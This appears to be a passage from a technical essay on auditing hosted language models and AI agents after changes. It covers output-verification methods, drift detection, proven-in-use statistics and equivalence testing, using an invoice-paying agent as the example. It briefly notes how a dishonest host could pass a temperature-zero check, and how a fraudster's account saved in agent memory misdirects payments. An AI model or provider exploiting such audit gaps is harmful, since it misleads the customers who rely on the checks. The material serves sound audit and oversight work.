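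Karvonen and colleagues describe a way to check a hosted model without inspecting the provider's servers. They mention a bug in Anthropic's serving software that went undetected for weeks. It kept the model from choosing the most likely tokens, and some answers to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters. A fingerprint of the weights would not have revealed the bug, because the fault was in the software that ran them.

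Their main method, Token-DiFR, exploits the way language models choose words. At each step the model gives every possible token $i$ a score $\ell_i$. The serving software adds some random noise $g_i$, multiplied by a setting $T$ called the temperature, and picks the token with the highest total:

$$z_i = \ell_i + T g_i.$$

The noise comes from a random number generator, which always produces the same numbers if it starts from the same seed. Someone with a trusted copy of the model and the provider's seed can therefore work out which token the provider should have chosen. If the provider chose $t^*$ and the checker's copy prefers $\hat{t}$, the discrepancy is

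$$\delta = z_{\hat{t}} - z_{t^*}.$$

The gap is zero when the checker's copy and the provider choose the same token. Suppose the checker's copy gives "Meier" a total of 8.31 and "Maier" 8.29, and the provider's text has "Maier". The gap of 0.02 could easily come from rounding, but a gap of 4 would be hard to explain that way. The checker averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the average from setups known to be correct.

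Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three open models with up to 30 billion parameters. When the provider's setup was correct, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. They then stored the weights with 4 bits per number, a common way to save memory that can reduce quality. Given a sample of 300 output tokens from each model, the method would give the compressed model a higher discrepancy score than the original more than 99.9% of the time.

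Smaller changes were harder to detect. Detecting compression of only the model's short-term working memory typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. When the standard version of the method had to tolerate differences between types of hardware, it could not reliably detect a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 in the largest model, even with 10,000 tokens. It could do so with a few thousand tokens when the provider and the checker used the same hardware and software.

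The check requires no extra work from the provider. The checker runs the model once over the finished text, which is faster than generating it, and can examine just a small random sample of the traffic. The check is also fairly hard to cheat. A simpler check measures the text's average likelihood under the trusted model. A provider can defeat that one by compressing the model and adjusting the temperature until the average looks right, but this did not work against Token-DiFR.

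The checker needs the model's weights, so customers of closed models such as GPT or Claude can't use this method, though the companies behind those models could use it on their own servers. A customer using an open model can check without a shared seed by setting the temperature to zero, which removes the sampling noise. Karvonen and colleagues audited several public hosts of a Llama model this way. However, a dishonest host could pass this check by running the proper model only for requests at temperature zero.

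A variant called Activation-DiFR can detect 4-bit compression from two tokens and needs no shared seed. The provider has to send compressed fingerprints of the model's internal calculations along with the text. These fingerprints show that the right model processed the text, but not that the model wrote it.

### Choosing what to include

All these methods check only what is on the list or in the specification. The table shows how the invoice company's choice would affect its verdict on four changes, if it hosted the model itself.

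| Change | Hash the code only | Hash code, instructions, tools and weights | Hash everything, including memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone corrects a spelling mistake in the instructions | Same agent | New agent | New agent |
| The company installs a new model | Same agent | New agent | New agent |
| The agent saves a new supplier's correct bank details | Same agent | Same agent | New agent |
| The agent saves a fraudster's account number under a supplier's name | Same agent | Same agent | New agent |

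If the company hashes everything, the agent counts as new whenever it saves a note, and its record might never cover more than one task. If the company leaves out the memory, the check misses the fraudster's account number, and every later payment to that supplier may go to the fraudster. None of the three lists separates the last two rows, because a hash can show that a file has changed but not whether the change matters.

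Binding Agent ID's identifier combines the program's fingerprint with the owner's identity and a fingerprint of the security settings, which include a template of the owner's face. If the company sells the agent, or the owner has to scan their face again, the identifier changes but the failure rate presumably doesn't. The identifier also stays the same if the provider of the remote model replaces it, though that could change the failure rate. The design suits Lin and colleagues' purpose, which is to tie each action to a person who can answer for it. Zhang and colleagues allow a longer list of components, which may include the hash of the weights, the instruction template, the tool permissions and the safety policy.

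A company can let the memory change, but only through recorded steps. Zhao and Zhao's rule for moving agents works this way, requiring that new memory traceably continue the old, and so does Binding Agent ID's chain of proofs. The company could then trace a bad account number back to the invoice it came from. The number would still get into the memory, though, because reading an invoice and saving its bank details is a normal step.

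Whether serving software counts as "the same" can be a matter of degree. Karvonen and colleagues ran one model with two respected programs, vLLM and Hugging Face's software. Switching to Hugging Face's software changed the output about as much as compressing the model's working memory did. Because they counted that compression as a fault, they left the Hugging Face runs out of their main definition of correct behavior. They say users must decide for themselves whether to accept such differences. Anyone who checks components through their output therefore has to choose a tolerance, just as a test of behavioral equivalence requires an equivalence margin.

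### Run-to-run variation

If two agents have exactly the same components and receive the same inputs under the same conditions, they should fail with the same probabilities. But they may not give the same answer each time, even at temperature zero.

Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of additions can affect the total. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 rounds to 1.01. In a language model, the order can depend on how many other customers' requests the server is handling. If two tokens have almost the same score, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

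In an experiment that Karvonen and colleagues cite, Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, gave one large model the same input 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different outputs. They also showed that specially written software can remove most of this variation as long as the hardware stays the same. A checker could then rerun the model on the same hardware and look for an exact match, but many providers use several kinds of hardware.

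This variation matters little for a long track record. The 4,000 invoices went through the server at busy and quiet times, so the count of 40 failures already includes the variation's effect. It matters more when someone draws a conclusion from one case. An agent that handles a difficult invoice correctly in a test could get the same invoice wrong the next day, even if its components haven't changed.

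### Ariane 5

An agent can also fail because its work has changed, even if its components are identical. Schäbe and Braband (2015), in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, discuss the first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5 on 4 June 1996. Its engineers had reused an entire navigation subsystem, including the software, from the successful Ariane 4.

The software converted several measurements from one number format to another, and a value too large for the new format would cause an error. The Ariane 4 engineers protected four of the variables against such errors. They left three others unprotected to save computing time, because they believed those values could never get that large. One of the three was related to the rocket's horizontal motion. Ariane 5 followed a different flight path with greater horizontal acceleration, and the value became too large. The main navigation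 computer and its backup both crashed because they ran the same software. They sent out diagnostic data, which the autopilot treated as real position and speed readings, and the flight failed.

The hashes of the old and new software would have matched exactly. The software's record was also genuine. Schäbe and Braband assume that the component worked without error on all 116 Ariane 4 flights up to 2003, three of which failed for other reasons. The project had cut back on testing because of the software's good history, but none of those flights had tested how the software would handle the larger values.

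The invoice agent's new suppliers pose a milder version of the same problem. An agent that has mostly paid familiar suppliers has had few chances to show how it handles unknown bank details, and checking its components cannot supply that missing evidence.

### Proven-in-use arguments

In a *proven-in-use argument*, engineers rely on a component's service history to justify using it in a new safety-related role. Schäbe, of the inspection company TÜV Rheinland, and Braband, of Siemens, set out the assumptions that the statistics in these arguments depend on.

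They start with software that has no random element, so that its output depends only on the inputs it has received so far. Some sequences of inputs lead to a wrong output. The failures look random because the outside world supplies those sequences at unpredictable times. Let $X_i(t)$ be the number of failures that fault $i$ has caused by time $t$. The total is

$$X(t) = \sum_i X_i(t).$$

If each fault rarely causes a failure, the faults act independently, and conditions stay the same, the failures from all the faults combined approximately follow a *Poisson process*, in which failures occur at a constant average rate $\lambda$. This holds even if the failures from each fault follow a more complicated pattern. The probability of no failures in $t$ hours is $e^{-\lambda t}$.

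That lets us calculate how long a record has to be. A component that failed once in 100,000 hours on average would have only a 5% chance of running for 300,000 hours without a failure, because $e^{-3} \approx 0.05$. According to Schäbe and Braband, the general safety standard IEC 61508 requires about 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure for its lowest safety level. A European railway standard recommends a million hours and at least two years of experience for the two highest levels. If each Ariane 4 flight lasted about an hour, the navigation software had run for at most 116 hours in flight, far too few for any of these levels even if the flight path had stayed the same.

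The formula is useful only if its assumptions hold at least approximately. The component has to work in a stable environment that is typical of its future use. The operators have to observe and record every failure. They also need complete records of when each unit was in use and when it was out of service, or they will not know what to divide the number of failures by.

The invoice company keeps good records because its staff check every task, but the other assumptions are more doubtful. If the mix of suppliers changes, conditions are no longer stable. The agent's memory can link failures, because one wrong account number stored there can misdirect a series of payments and will survive a restart. Fraudsters also don't send invoices at random. If one of them finds a layout that fools the agent, more invoices with that layout will probably follow. The language model's randomness is less of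 a concern, because Schäbe and Braband say their method can treat it like random input from outside.

They also conclude that a component with bugs fixed usually has to count as a different component, even though the fixes are meant to improve it. $\lambda$ is the sum of the rates of all the faults, and a fix removes one fault but may introduce others, so the old record measures a rate that no longer applies. Engineers could treat the old rate as a cautious estimate if they knew that the fix had added no new faults, but they rarely know that. Schäbe and Braband point to other models for software that changes over time, in which the failure rate can vary.

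If the rule were applied strictly, many AI agents would have almost no track record. Suppose the company handles 1,000 invoices a month and edits the agent's instructions every week. Each version would process about 250 invoices. At the old rate of one misdirected payment in 2,000 tasks, seven out of eight versions would misdirect no payments at all, and a week's results would barely distinguish them from an agent that made twice as many errors.

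### Tracing which evidence a change affects

A company can keep part of an agent's record after a change and discard the rest. In *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*, Jaradat, Graydon and Bate (2014) propose a method for finding which evidence a change puts in doubt. They designed it for *safety cases*, in which developers of critical systems set out the evidence that a system is safe and explain how it supports that conclusion.

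Each piece of evidence gets a list of the inputs that went into it, with their version numbers:

$$m = \{(a_1, v_1), \dots, (a_n, v_n)\}.$$

When someone updates an input $a$ to version $v$, a program searches the lists. A piece of evidence is out of date if its list contains an older version of that input, that is, if $a = a_i$ and $v > v_i$ for some $i$. The search can also follow indirect links. If a reliability test feeds into a study of how parts can fail, and that study feeds into a larger analysis, a change that affects the test puts all three in doubt.

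Jaradat, Graydon and Bate give the example of a system that monitors the fuel level in a heavy vehicle, where running out of fuel can disable the steering and brakes. An engineer simplifies the software design by moving one process's tasks into another. An earlier analysis had shown that the processes could not block one another, but it used version 1.0 of the design. The new design is version 1.1, so the program marks the analysis as suspect and the engineers know to run it again. The processes may still be unable to block one another, but the old analysis does not establish this for the new design.

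For the invoice agent, the lists might look like this:

| Evidence | Inputs | After a change of model | After a change of form-layout tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count of misdirected payments | Model, instructions, account-lookup tool, memory | Out of date | Still current |
| Count of formatting errors | Model, instructions, form-layout tool | Out of date | Out of date |
| Test that the bank tool refuses payments above a set limit | Bank tool | Still current | Still current |

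The last row shows that some evidence can remain valid even with a new model. If the bank tool's code enforces the limit, the limit applies whichever model requests the payment. The company can keep that evidence and focus on collecting new counts of misdirected payments and formatting errors.

The method shares some of hashing's weaknesses. Correcting a spelling mistake in the instructions creates a new version and makes both counts out of date. A change in the mix of suppliers doesn't change the table, because the lists don't include it. The company could, however, add a description of its suppliers as another input with its own version number.

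Reliable lists of inputs are also harder to draw up for a language model than for ordinary software. The table assumes that the form-layout tool has no effect on which account the agent pays. But the model typically reads a description of every tool before it acts, so rewording the layout tool's description could in principle affect which account it chooses. A cautious company would add all the tool descriptions to the inputs for both counts, and then almost any change would make both counts out of date. Jaradat, Graydon and Bate had not built or tested their method when they proposed it, so their paper does not show how often engineers would leave out an input that matters.

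## Detecting that an agent's behavior has changed

A company can trace a change through lists of inputs only if it knows that something has changed, and a hosted model can change without notice. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes two ways this happens. In "version drift", the provider keeps the model but changes how it is delivered, for example with new safety filters or default settings. In "product drift", the provider replaces or withdraws the model behind the same name. In both cases, the company can't tell from an earlier test result that it no longer applies, but it can still compare what the agent does now with what it did before.

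### The two-sample test

A *two-sample test* is a statistical test of whether two sets of observations come from the same distribution. Let $P$ be the distribution of the old version's behavior and $Q$ that of the new version's. The test starts from the *null hypothesis* that nothing has changed:

$$H_0: P = Q.$$

The tester collects a sample from each version, computes a distance between the samples, and works out how large that distance would usually be by chance if $P$ and $Q$ were equal. If the observed distance is above a threshold that it would exceed by chance only, say, 5% of the time, the tester rejects the null hypothesis and concludes that the versions differ.

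One way to find the threshold is a permutation test, which shuffles the data. The two versions of the invoice agent misdirected seven payments in 5,000 tasks, and five of the seven came from the updated version's 1,000 tasks. If the version made no difference, we could attach the labels "old" and "updated" to the tasks at random and usually get a similar split. But each misdirected payment has a one in five chance of landing among the 1,000 "updated" tasks, and five or more of the seven land there in only about 0.5% of shuffles. We picked the most alarming of three kinds of failure after seeing the table, so a cautious tester would triple that figure, but it would still be below 2%. The company therefore has fairly good evidence that something changed.

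The same test finds no change in the overall failure rates, which are equal. It also cannot distinguish a worse agent from a harder mix of invoices, but a tester can rule out the harder mix by giving both versions the same inputs.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, applied this idea to language models. They sent the same prompts to a hosted model and to a reference, and tested whether the two sets of answers had the same distribution. The reference can be a trusted copy of the weights or the same service at an earlier date.

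Text makes this difficult because there are so many possible answers. Two samples from the same model may not contain a single identical pair, so counting exact matches is of little use. Gao and colleagues instead use the *maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD, which relies on a *kernel*, a function $k(z,z')$ that scores how similar two answers $z$ and $z'$ are:

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{z,z'\sim P}[k(z,z')] + \mathbb{E}_{z,z'\sim Q}[k(z,z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P,\,z'\sim Q}[k(z,z')].$$

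The first term is the average similarity between two answers from the reference model, and the second is the same average for the hosted model. The last term subtracts twice the average similarity between a reference answer and a hosted answer. If the two models are the same, a hosted answer resembles a reference answer as much, on average, as two reference answers resemble each other, so the terms cancel.

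Their preferred kernel counts the positions where two answers to the same prompt have the same token. If we treat each word as a token, "Pay Meier 400" and "Pay Maier 400" match in two of three positions.

### How the kernel decides which differences count

If the invoice company used a kernel that only distinguishes success from failure, the MMD between its two versions would be zero. If the kernel also distinguishes kinds of failure, the MMD is the sum of the squared differences between the rates in the table. Formatting errors fell by 0.55 percentage points and misdirected payments rose by 0.45, so they account for about 59% and 39% of the distance, respectively. Most of the measured change is then an improvement in a minor kind of error. The company could scale up misdirected payments tenfold in the kernel, which would raise their share to more than 98%.

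Some kernels are *universal*, meaning that the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are equal. A test that uses one will detect any difference given enough data, but it may need a very large sample. Gao and colleagues chose their token-matching kernel because it works with small samples, and they acknowledge that it can miss some differences completely. Suppose an agent has to pick one of two invoices and pay it. The old version writes "Meier, account 1" half the time and "Maier, account 2" the other half. The new version writes "Meier, account 2" half the time and "Maier, account 1" the other half. Each word appears in each position as often as before, so the distance is zero, although every payment now goes to the wrong account.

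### Experiments and the 2024 audit

Gao and colleagues first tried the test on changes they made themselves. They took 25 short extracts from Wikipedia in five languages and had five open models continue each one for up to 50 tokens. They compared the original models with altered ones, using an average of 10 samples per prompt. Some alterations stored the weights with fewer bits, and another added a watermark, a statistical pattern that makes a provider's text recognizable.

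The test's median *power*, or probability of detecting a real change, was 77.4%. Its power was much lower when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit weights, but few users would mind that change, since 16-bit weights are common.

They also fine-tuned a model (trained it further) on 1,000 examples of computer code. After one pass through the examples, the test detected the change more than half the time, even though the prompts were still encyclopedia text. So a company that fine-tunes its agent on one type of invoice can't assume that the agent still handles other types the same way. The experiment did not measure whether the model got worse at encyclopedia text.

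In summer 2024 they audited 31 hosted versions of four Llama models from nine companies, comparing them with the weights Meta released. They accepted both 32-bit and 16-bit weights as genuine and flagged a version only if its text differed from both. Eleven of the 31 failed, including all of Perplexity's. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model was about as far from Meta's release as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Testing one set of prompts on one host cost less than a dollar. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, whose versions all passed. The paper discloses this and states that no audited company saw the results before publication.

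Distance between texts is only a rough guide to quality. On programming tasks with automatic checks, it accounted for about 39% of the variation in how much accuracy differed between hosts. In some pairs, the texts were far apart even though both sides solved fewer than 10% of the tasks. In one such pair, Perplexity's model wrote incorrect code and a heavily compressed copy wrote nonsense. Both failures count the same in an accuracy score, but a comparison of failure distributions should distinguish them, because people notice nonsense much sooner than plausible code with a mistake in it.

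### Later tests and audits

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, wanted a test that a dishonest provider could not easily recognize. Their method sends ordinary user questions and asks each one only once. For each question, the tester also draws $m = 100$ answers from a trusted copy of the model. Every answer gets a score $s$ based on how far down the trusted copy's list of likely next tokens its words come, and the hosted answer $i$ gets a rank among the 100:

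$$r_i = \frac{1}{m}\Big(\#\{j : s_{ij} < s_i\} + U_i \cdot \#\{j : s_{ij} = s_i\}\Big),$$

where $U_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the hosted model is genuine, its answers are equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so over 100 questions the ranks should spread evenly between 0 and 1. If it is a compressed copy that chooses unlikely words more often, too many ranks will be near 1.

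A provider might also send only some requests to a cheaper model, so Zhu and colleagues averaged the detection rate over every possible share of substituted requests, from none to all. For three models compressed to 4 bits, their test averaged 0.39 to 0.64, compared with 0.21 to 0.63 for MMD. For two of the three models at 8 bits, their test averaged 0.049. Every test allowed a 5% false alarm rate, so theirs flagged these two about as often as it would have flagged unchanged models.

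In a small audit of commercial hosts, both tests flagged a Llama model at two companies, Nebius and Novita. MMD also flagged a Mistral model at Hugging Face every time, because each answer was missing a space at the start. This shifted every character by one position, so the characters no longer matched. When Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the detection rate fell to 21%.

Unlike Token-DiFR, which needs the model's weights, the method that Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) present in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* needs only the text that a service returns. They look for "border inputs", where two tokens are practically tied as the model's first choice. They send random inputs three times each at the lowest temperature and keep those that produce more than one first token. If one of these inputs later gives the same token every time, the model has probably changed.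 They show theoretically that as the temperature approaches zero, a small change in the model becomes extremely easy to detect from a tie but almost impossible to detect from an input with one clear first choice. They easily found border inputs on most of the 131 hosted endpoints they tested. In controlled tests, the method cost about a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest method that uses only text.

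At that price, a company could check its provider every night. But a separate test each night with a 5% false alarm rate would produce about 18 false alarms a year even if nothing changed. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a monitoring service that accumulates evidence over successive rounds before it reports a change. The paper also reports large differences in stability between providers that offer a model under the same name.

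A change may also affect only a few inputs. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) covers relays, which pass requests on to a model provider. It tests each prompt separately and combines the results, because averaging over many uninformative prompts could hide the few revealing ones. The invoice company has the same problem if only invoices from new suppliers cause misdirected payments.

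### AgentAssay and behavioral fingerprints

An agent also chooses tools, recovers from errors and spends money along the way, and a comparison of final answers misses all of that. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, an open-source testing system, reduces each run of an agent to a *behavioral fingerprint* of 14 numbers. They cover six groups of features:

- how often the agent used each tool;
- the number of steps, how deeply tool calls were nested and how often the reasoning branched;
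- the length and complexity of the final output;
- the mix of actions, such as reasoning, calling a tool and responding;
- whether errors occurred and how often the agent recovered from them;
- the total cost and the average cost per step.

To compare a baseline version $b$ with a candidate version $c$, AgentAssay uses Hotelling's $T^2$, a standard test for a difference between averages of several measurements at once:

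$$T^2 = \frac{\mathbf{d}^\top \mathbf{S}^{-1}\,\mathbf{d}}{1/n_b + 1/n_c}.$$

Here $\mathbf{d}$ is the difference between the two versions' average fingerprints, $n_b$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of runs, and $\mathbf{S}$ describes how much the features vary from run to run, individually and together. A two-step difference counts heavily if the agent nearly always takes the same number of steps, and little if that number varies widely.

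AgentAssay has a separate rule for deciding whether an agent has got worse at its job. The new version fails if its success rate has dropped by a statistically significant amount and the drop is at least $\delta$, a minimum that the operator sets. It passes if the drop is not significant and there were enough runs to detect a drop of $\delta$. Otherwise the result is "inconclusive". The same three outcomes apply when an agent has to meet a fixed success rate. If the required rate is 85% and an agent succeeds in 45 of 50 runs (90%), the result is inconclusive, and the agent would need about 200 runs at 90% to pass.

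Bhardwaj tested the system in 7,605 short runs with five models on shopping, customer support and coding tasks. Stopping each test as soon as the evidence was sufficient cut the number of runs from 100 to 22. He also reports that fingerprints had 86% power where pass/fail testing had none, but elsewhere he gives 79% and 80% for the same result. The comparison is hard to interpret because every agent succeeded in all its runs, which left pass/fail tests with nothing to detect. Bhardwaj had not introduced any faults either, so nobody can say how many of the differences the fingerprint test reported were false alarms. He also reports 94% power for the complete system without any new runs, although he explains that comparing two versions requires new runs of the new one. He plans experiments with deliberate faults, which would be a much better test.

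Fingerprints could still help detect that an agent has started to work differently, for example by taking more steps to reach the same answer. They would be less useful to the invoice company, because none of the 14 numbers indicates which account received the money. A misdirected payment can therefore have the same fingerprint as a correct one.

### Detectable but harmless changes

All these tests take exact equality as the null hypothesis, but two models with different weights almost never produce exactly the same distribution of text. A test with a sensitive enough distance measure will detect a difference between nearly any two versions if the sample is large enough. Chauvin and colleagues note that detecting a change is trivial with too many samples and nearly impossible with too few. Rejecting the null hypothesis shows that the versions differ, but the difference may be unimportant,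 such as a missing space.

Testers can reduce the problem by accepting more than one setup as normal, as Gao and colleagues did with 16-bit and 32-bit weights. *API-TAIL* (2026) makes this a general principle for audits of hosted models. An honest provider may run the right model with different settings from the auditor's, so an auditor who compares it with a single reference setup confuses legitimate settings with model substitution.

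These tests are most valuable for detecting changes that nobody announced. If the company replaced the model, it already knows that $P$ and $Q$ differ, and a test that confirms the difference adds almost nothing. When a test detects a change, someone still has to find out whether the agent's failures have changed.

### Changes that go undetected

A test that finds no difference may have been too weak to detect one. Zhu and colleagues could not detect 8-bit compression in two models, but Gao and colleagues had detected it with good power in their own set of models, using longer answers, more samples and a higher temperature. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) reviews this research and cites a finding by Cai and colleagues that tests based on software alone are unreliable against subtle substitutions.

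Rare failures make the problem worse. Bhardwaj gives a standard formula for the number of runs needed from each version to detect a change in a rate from $p_b$ to $p_c$:

$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha} + z_{1-\beta})^2\,[\,p_b(1-p_b) + p_c(1-p_c)\,]}{(p_b - p_c)^2}.$$

The $z$ values come from the normal distribution. For a 5% false alarm rate and 90% power, they are about 1.64 and 1.28. The formula is only approximate for very rare events, but it gives a good idea of the scale for the invoice agent:

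| Change in the failure rate | Tasks needed from each version |
|---|---|
| Misdirected payments rise from 0.05% to 0.50% | about 2,300 |
| Formatting errors double from 0.75% to 1.50% | about 3,400 |
| Misdirected payments double from 0.05% to 0.10% | about 51,000 |

The company would need about 15 times as many tasks to notice a doubling of misdirected payments as to notice a doubling of formatting errors. At 1,000 invoices a month, collecting 51,000 tasks would take more than four years, and the provider would probably have retired the model by then.

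Routine tests before an update are much smaller. Bhardwaj recommends at most 30 runs per test scenario for typical software pipelines, which he considers enough to detect a drop of 15 percentage points in the success rate. If an agent misdirects one payment in 200, there is an 86% chance that 30 runs will include no misdirected payments. A test that finds none is therefore compatible with no change, but also with a tenfold rise in misdirected payments. To show that the rate has not risen by more than a stated amount, the company would have to assume that it has and collect enough evidence to reject that assumption. Procedures such as TOST (two one-sided tests) use this principle.

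## Showing that failures are equivalent within a margin

A company that wants to keep its agent's permissions unchanged after an update needs evidence that the failure rate has not changed by more than a stated amount. A two-sample test that finds no difference does not provide that evidence, as *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* notes.

### Two one-sided tests

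TOST puts the burden of proof on whoever claims two versions are equivalent. The statistician Donald Schuirmann described the procedure in 1987 for drug studies, where a manufacturer may need to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an established one.

Let $\Delta$ be the updated version's true failure rate minus the old version's. Before looking at any results, the company chooses an equivalence margin $m$. Then it takes these steps:

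1. Assume that the updated version is worse by at least the margin, $\Delta \ge m$, and check whether the data reject this.
2. Assume that it is better by at least the margin, $\Delta \le -m$, and check that too.
3. If the data reject both assumptions, conclude that $\Delta$ lies between $-m$ and $m$.

Write $d$ for the observed difference and $s$ for its standard error, which is the typical size of the error that chance introduces into $d$. The two test statistics are

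$$z_1 = \frac{m-d}{s}, \qquad z_2 = \frac{m+d}{s}.$$

Each has to exceed 1.645 for a test at the 5% level. Both versions of the invoice agent failed on 1.0% of tasks, so $d = 0$, and the standard error is

$$s = \sqrt{0.01 \times 0.99 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{4000}+\tfrac{1}{1000}\right)} \approx 0.0035,$$

or 0.35 percentage points. With a margin of one point, both statistics are about 2.8 and the versions pass. With a margin of half a point, both are about 1.4 and the versions don't pass.

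We can get the same answer from a confidence interval. The 90% interval for the difference is $d \pm 1.645s$, which here is 0 ± 0.58 points. The versions are equivalent if the whole interval lies inside the margin, and this one fits inside ±1 point but not inside ±0.5. The company has too few tasks to rule out a difference of more than half a point, but the result does not show that there is one.

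A 90% interval, rather than the 95% most studies report, is strict enough here because it keeps the chance of wrongly finding equivalence to at most 5%. The updated version can't be both much worse and much better, so at most one of the two assumptions is true, and the company makes this error only if it rejects that one.

The pass rule in Bhardwaj's AgentAssay is more lenient than TOST, because it requires only that a large enough test find no significant drop. Suppose the operator wants to detect a 5-point drop in success rate, the standard error is 2 points and the observed drop is 3 points. The observed drop is only 1.5 standard errors, so it isn't significant, and the test had about an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point drop. If the operator considers that chance high enough, the version passes. It would fail TOST with a 5-point margin, because the data are compatible with a drop of up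 to 6.3 points.

### Non-inferiority

The second test in TOST prevents the company from calling two versions equivalent when the new one is much better. A company that only wants to know whether it can leave permissions in place can usually skip that test and run the first alone. It is then testing *non-inferiority*, meaning that the new version is not worse than the old by more than the margin. Medical researchers use this design when a new treatment has some other advantage, which they weigh against a possible small loss of effectiveness. *baymedr*, which presents software for such tests, lists fewer side effects, lower cost and easier use as examples of such advantages.

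Adding the second test can reverse the result. *AltRA-Test* (2026) describes a way to decide whether a language model can replace a person on a panel that labels data. The model passes if the panel's agreement does not fall by more than a margin. Better models passed this non-inferiority test 98.4% of the time, but only 3.0% of the time when the researchers also required that agreement not rise by more than the margin. The researchers had calibrated the test for non-inferiority only, which may have made the drop steeper, but a model that improves the panel should fail the two-sided version anyway.

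Inherited trust usually needs only the one-sided test. The company let the old agent release payments because its failure rate was low enough, and an agent that fails less often also meets that condition. Non-inferiority therefore avoids the odd result of Ferrario's criterion, under which an improved system is a new system. The old failure rate no longer predicts the new one, but the old rate plus the margin is an upper limit. That limit is enough for the company to decide on permissions, but a manager planning how many clerks to employ for corrections would want equivalence.

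A large improvement can still be worth investigating. If the updated version has far fewer recorded formatting errors, the new model may be better at filling in forms, but staff may also have stopped recording trivial errors. In a non-inferiority test, weaker checking looks the same as a more reliable agent.

### Choosing the margin

Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026), in *Response drift across frontier large language models*, had 47 people rate how closely ten models' answers to 62 questions matched expert-approved answers. Eight of the models had very similar average scores. Using the same ratings, all 28 pairs among those eight were equivalent within a margin of ±5 points, but only 24 were equivalent within ±3 points.

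For that reason the tester has to fix the margin before seeing the data. If the invoice company chose ±0.6 points after calculating an interval of ±0.58, its versions would pass, but the test would mean nothing. The company could still honestly report that its data rule out an overall difference of more than 0.58 points. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports its results this way. It gives the smallest margin at which each comparison would have passed and calls these figures "exclusion bounds", not declarations of equivalence.

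One way researchers have justified a margin is by finding the smallest difference that people notice. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of patients with back pain who mark their pain on a 100-millimeter line. They start to say they feel "slightly better" when the mark moves by about 9 millimeters, so a smaller difference between two treatments may not matter to them.

*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) bases its margin on how much human annotators vary. A company could likewise base its margin on how much its old agent's failure rate varied from month to month. This is realistic, but the more erratic the old agent was, the wider the margin for its successor would be.

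Researchers sometimes set a margin partly by how much data they can collect. *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026) compares AI-written exam questions with questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. It uses a margin of 0.2 standard deviations, partly because researchers conventionally treat smaller differences as trivial and partly because a margin of 0.1 would have required impractically large samples. The second reason is unrelated to how much harm a difference would do. A company that can't collect enough data to test at the margin it needs should say that the result is inconclusive and keep more supervision in place.

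A margin should also be smaller than any difference that would change the decision. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports equivalence within 5 percentage points in an experiment where a 5-point effect was large enough to count. As the paper acknowledges, its result is therefore compatible with an effect of that size.

The invoice company should probably start from the consequences of failure. It handles about 1,000 invoices a month, so each 0.1-point increase in the failure rate means one more failure a month. If its clerks can easily correct five more formatting errors a month, a margin of 0.5 points makes sense for formatting errors. But five more payments a month to strangers' accounts would be a disaster. Even a margin of 0.05 points, or one more misdirected payment every two months, would let the old rate double. An overall margin of one point has the same problem. It would let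 the failure rate rise from 1% to almost 2%, even though it sounds strict.

The right margin also depends on who checks the work afterward. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Iyer, Khetharpal and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft system that turns written rules for a call center into executable workflows. The team compared a cheaper model in a new software setup with a reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before answering) in a simpler setup. An AI judge accepted 80.6% of the first system's workflows and 79.8% of the second's, and the two were equivalent within the ±5-point margin the team had set in advance. Because a person reviews every workflow before anyone uses it, a few more errors would mostly take up more of the reviewer's time. The same margin would be far too wide for an agent that sends money without approval.

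Small losses can also add up if the company tests each version only against the one before. With a margin of 0.5 points, five updates could each pass and together raise the failure rate by almost 2.5 points. The company can prevent this by comparing every new version with the one that earned the permissions.

### Differences that are detectable but within the margin

*NOLLI* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of an ordinary test detecting differences that are small enough to count as unimportant in an equivalence test. The paper examines whether language models solve logic puzzles as well in Korean as in English. In eight of the benchmark's fifteen puzzle types, such as Sudoku, the same program generates the puzzles for both languages, and only the wording around them differs. The same statistics apply when comparing two versions of an agent.

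They set the margin at ±10 percentage points. This matches the precision of the benchmark's difficulty levels, which they had defined by the share of puzzles a reference model solves. For example, the model solves 50% of a "medium" puzzle set, give or take 10 points.

Choi and colleagues tested fifteen models, twelve of which solved enough puzzles for a useful comparison. The gaps between English and Korean ranged from 2.7 points in favor of Korean to 5.0 points in favor of English, and all twelve passed TOST. For three of the puzzle types, they could match each English puzzle with its Korean counterpart, giving 900 pairs per model. They ran McNemar's test on these pairs. The test uses only the pairs in which the model solved exactly one puzzle, and checks whether the solved puzzles are in one language more often than chance would explain. It detected a difference in four models, but their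 gaps were at most 4.8 points, and they were still equivalent within 10 points.

Both results can be true, because McNemar's test checks whether the gap is exactly zero and TOST checks whether it is smaller than 10 points. Choi and colleagues also ran McNemar's test on twelve models without correcting for multiple comparisons. The smallest p-value was about 0.01, so none of the four gaps would be significant after a standard correction.

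### A margin for each kind of failure

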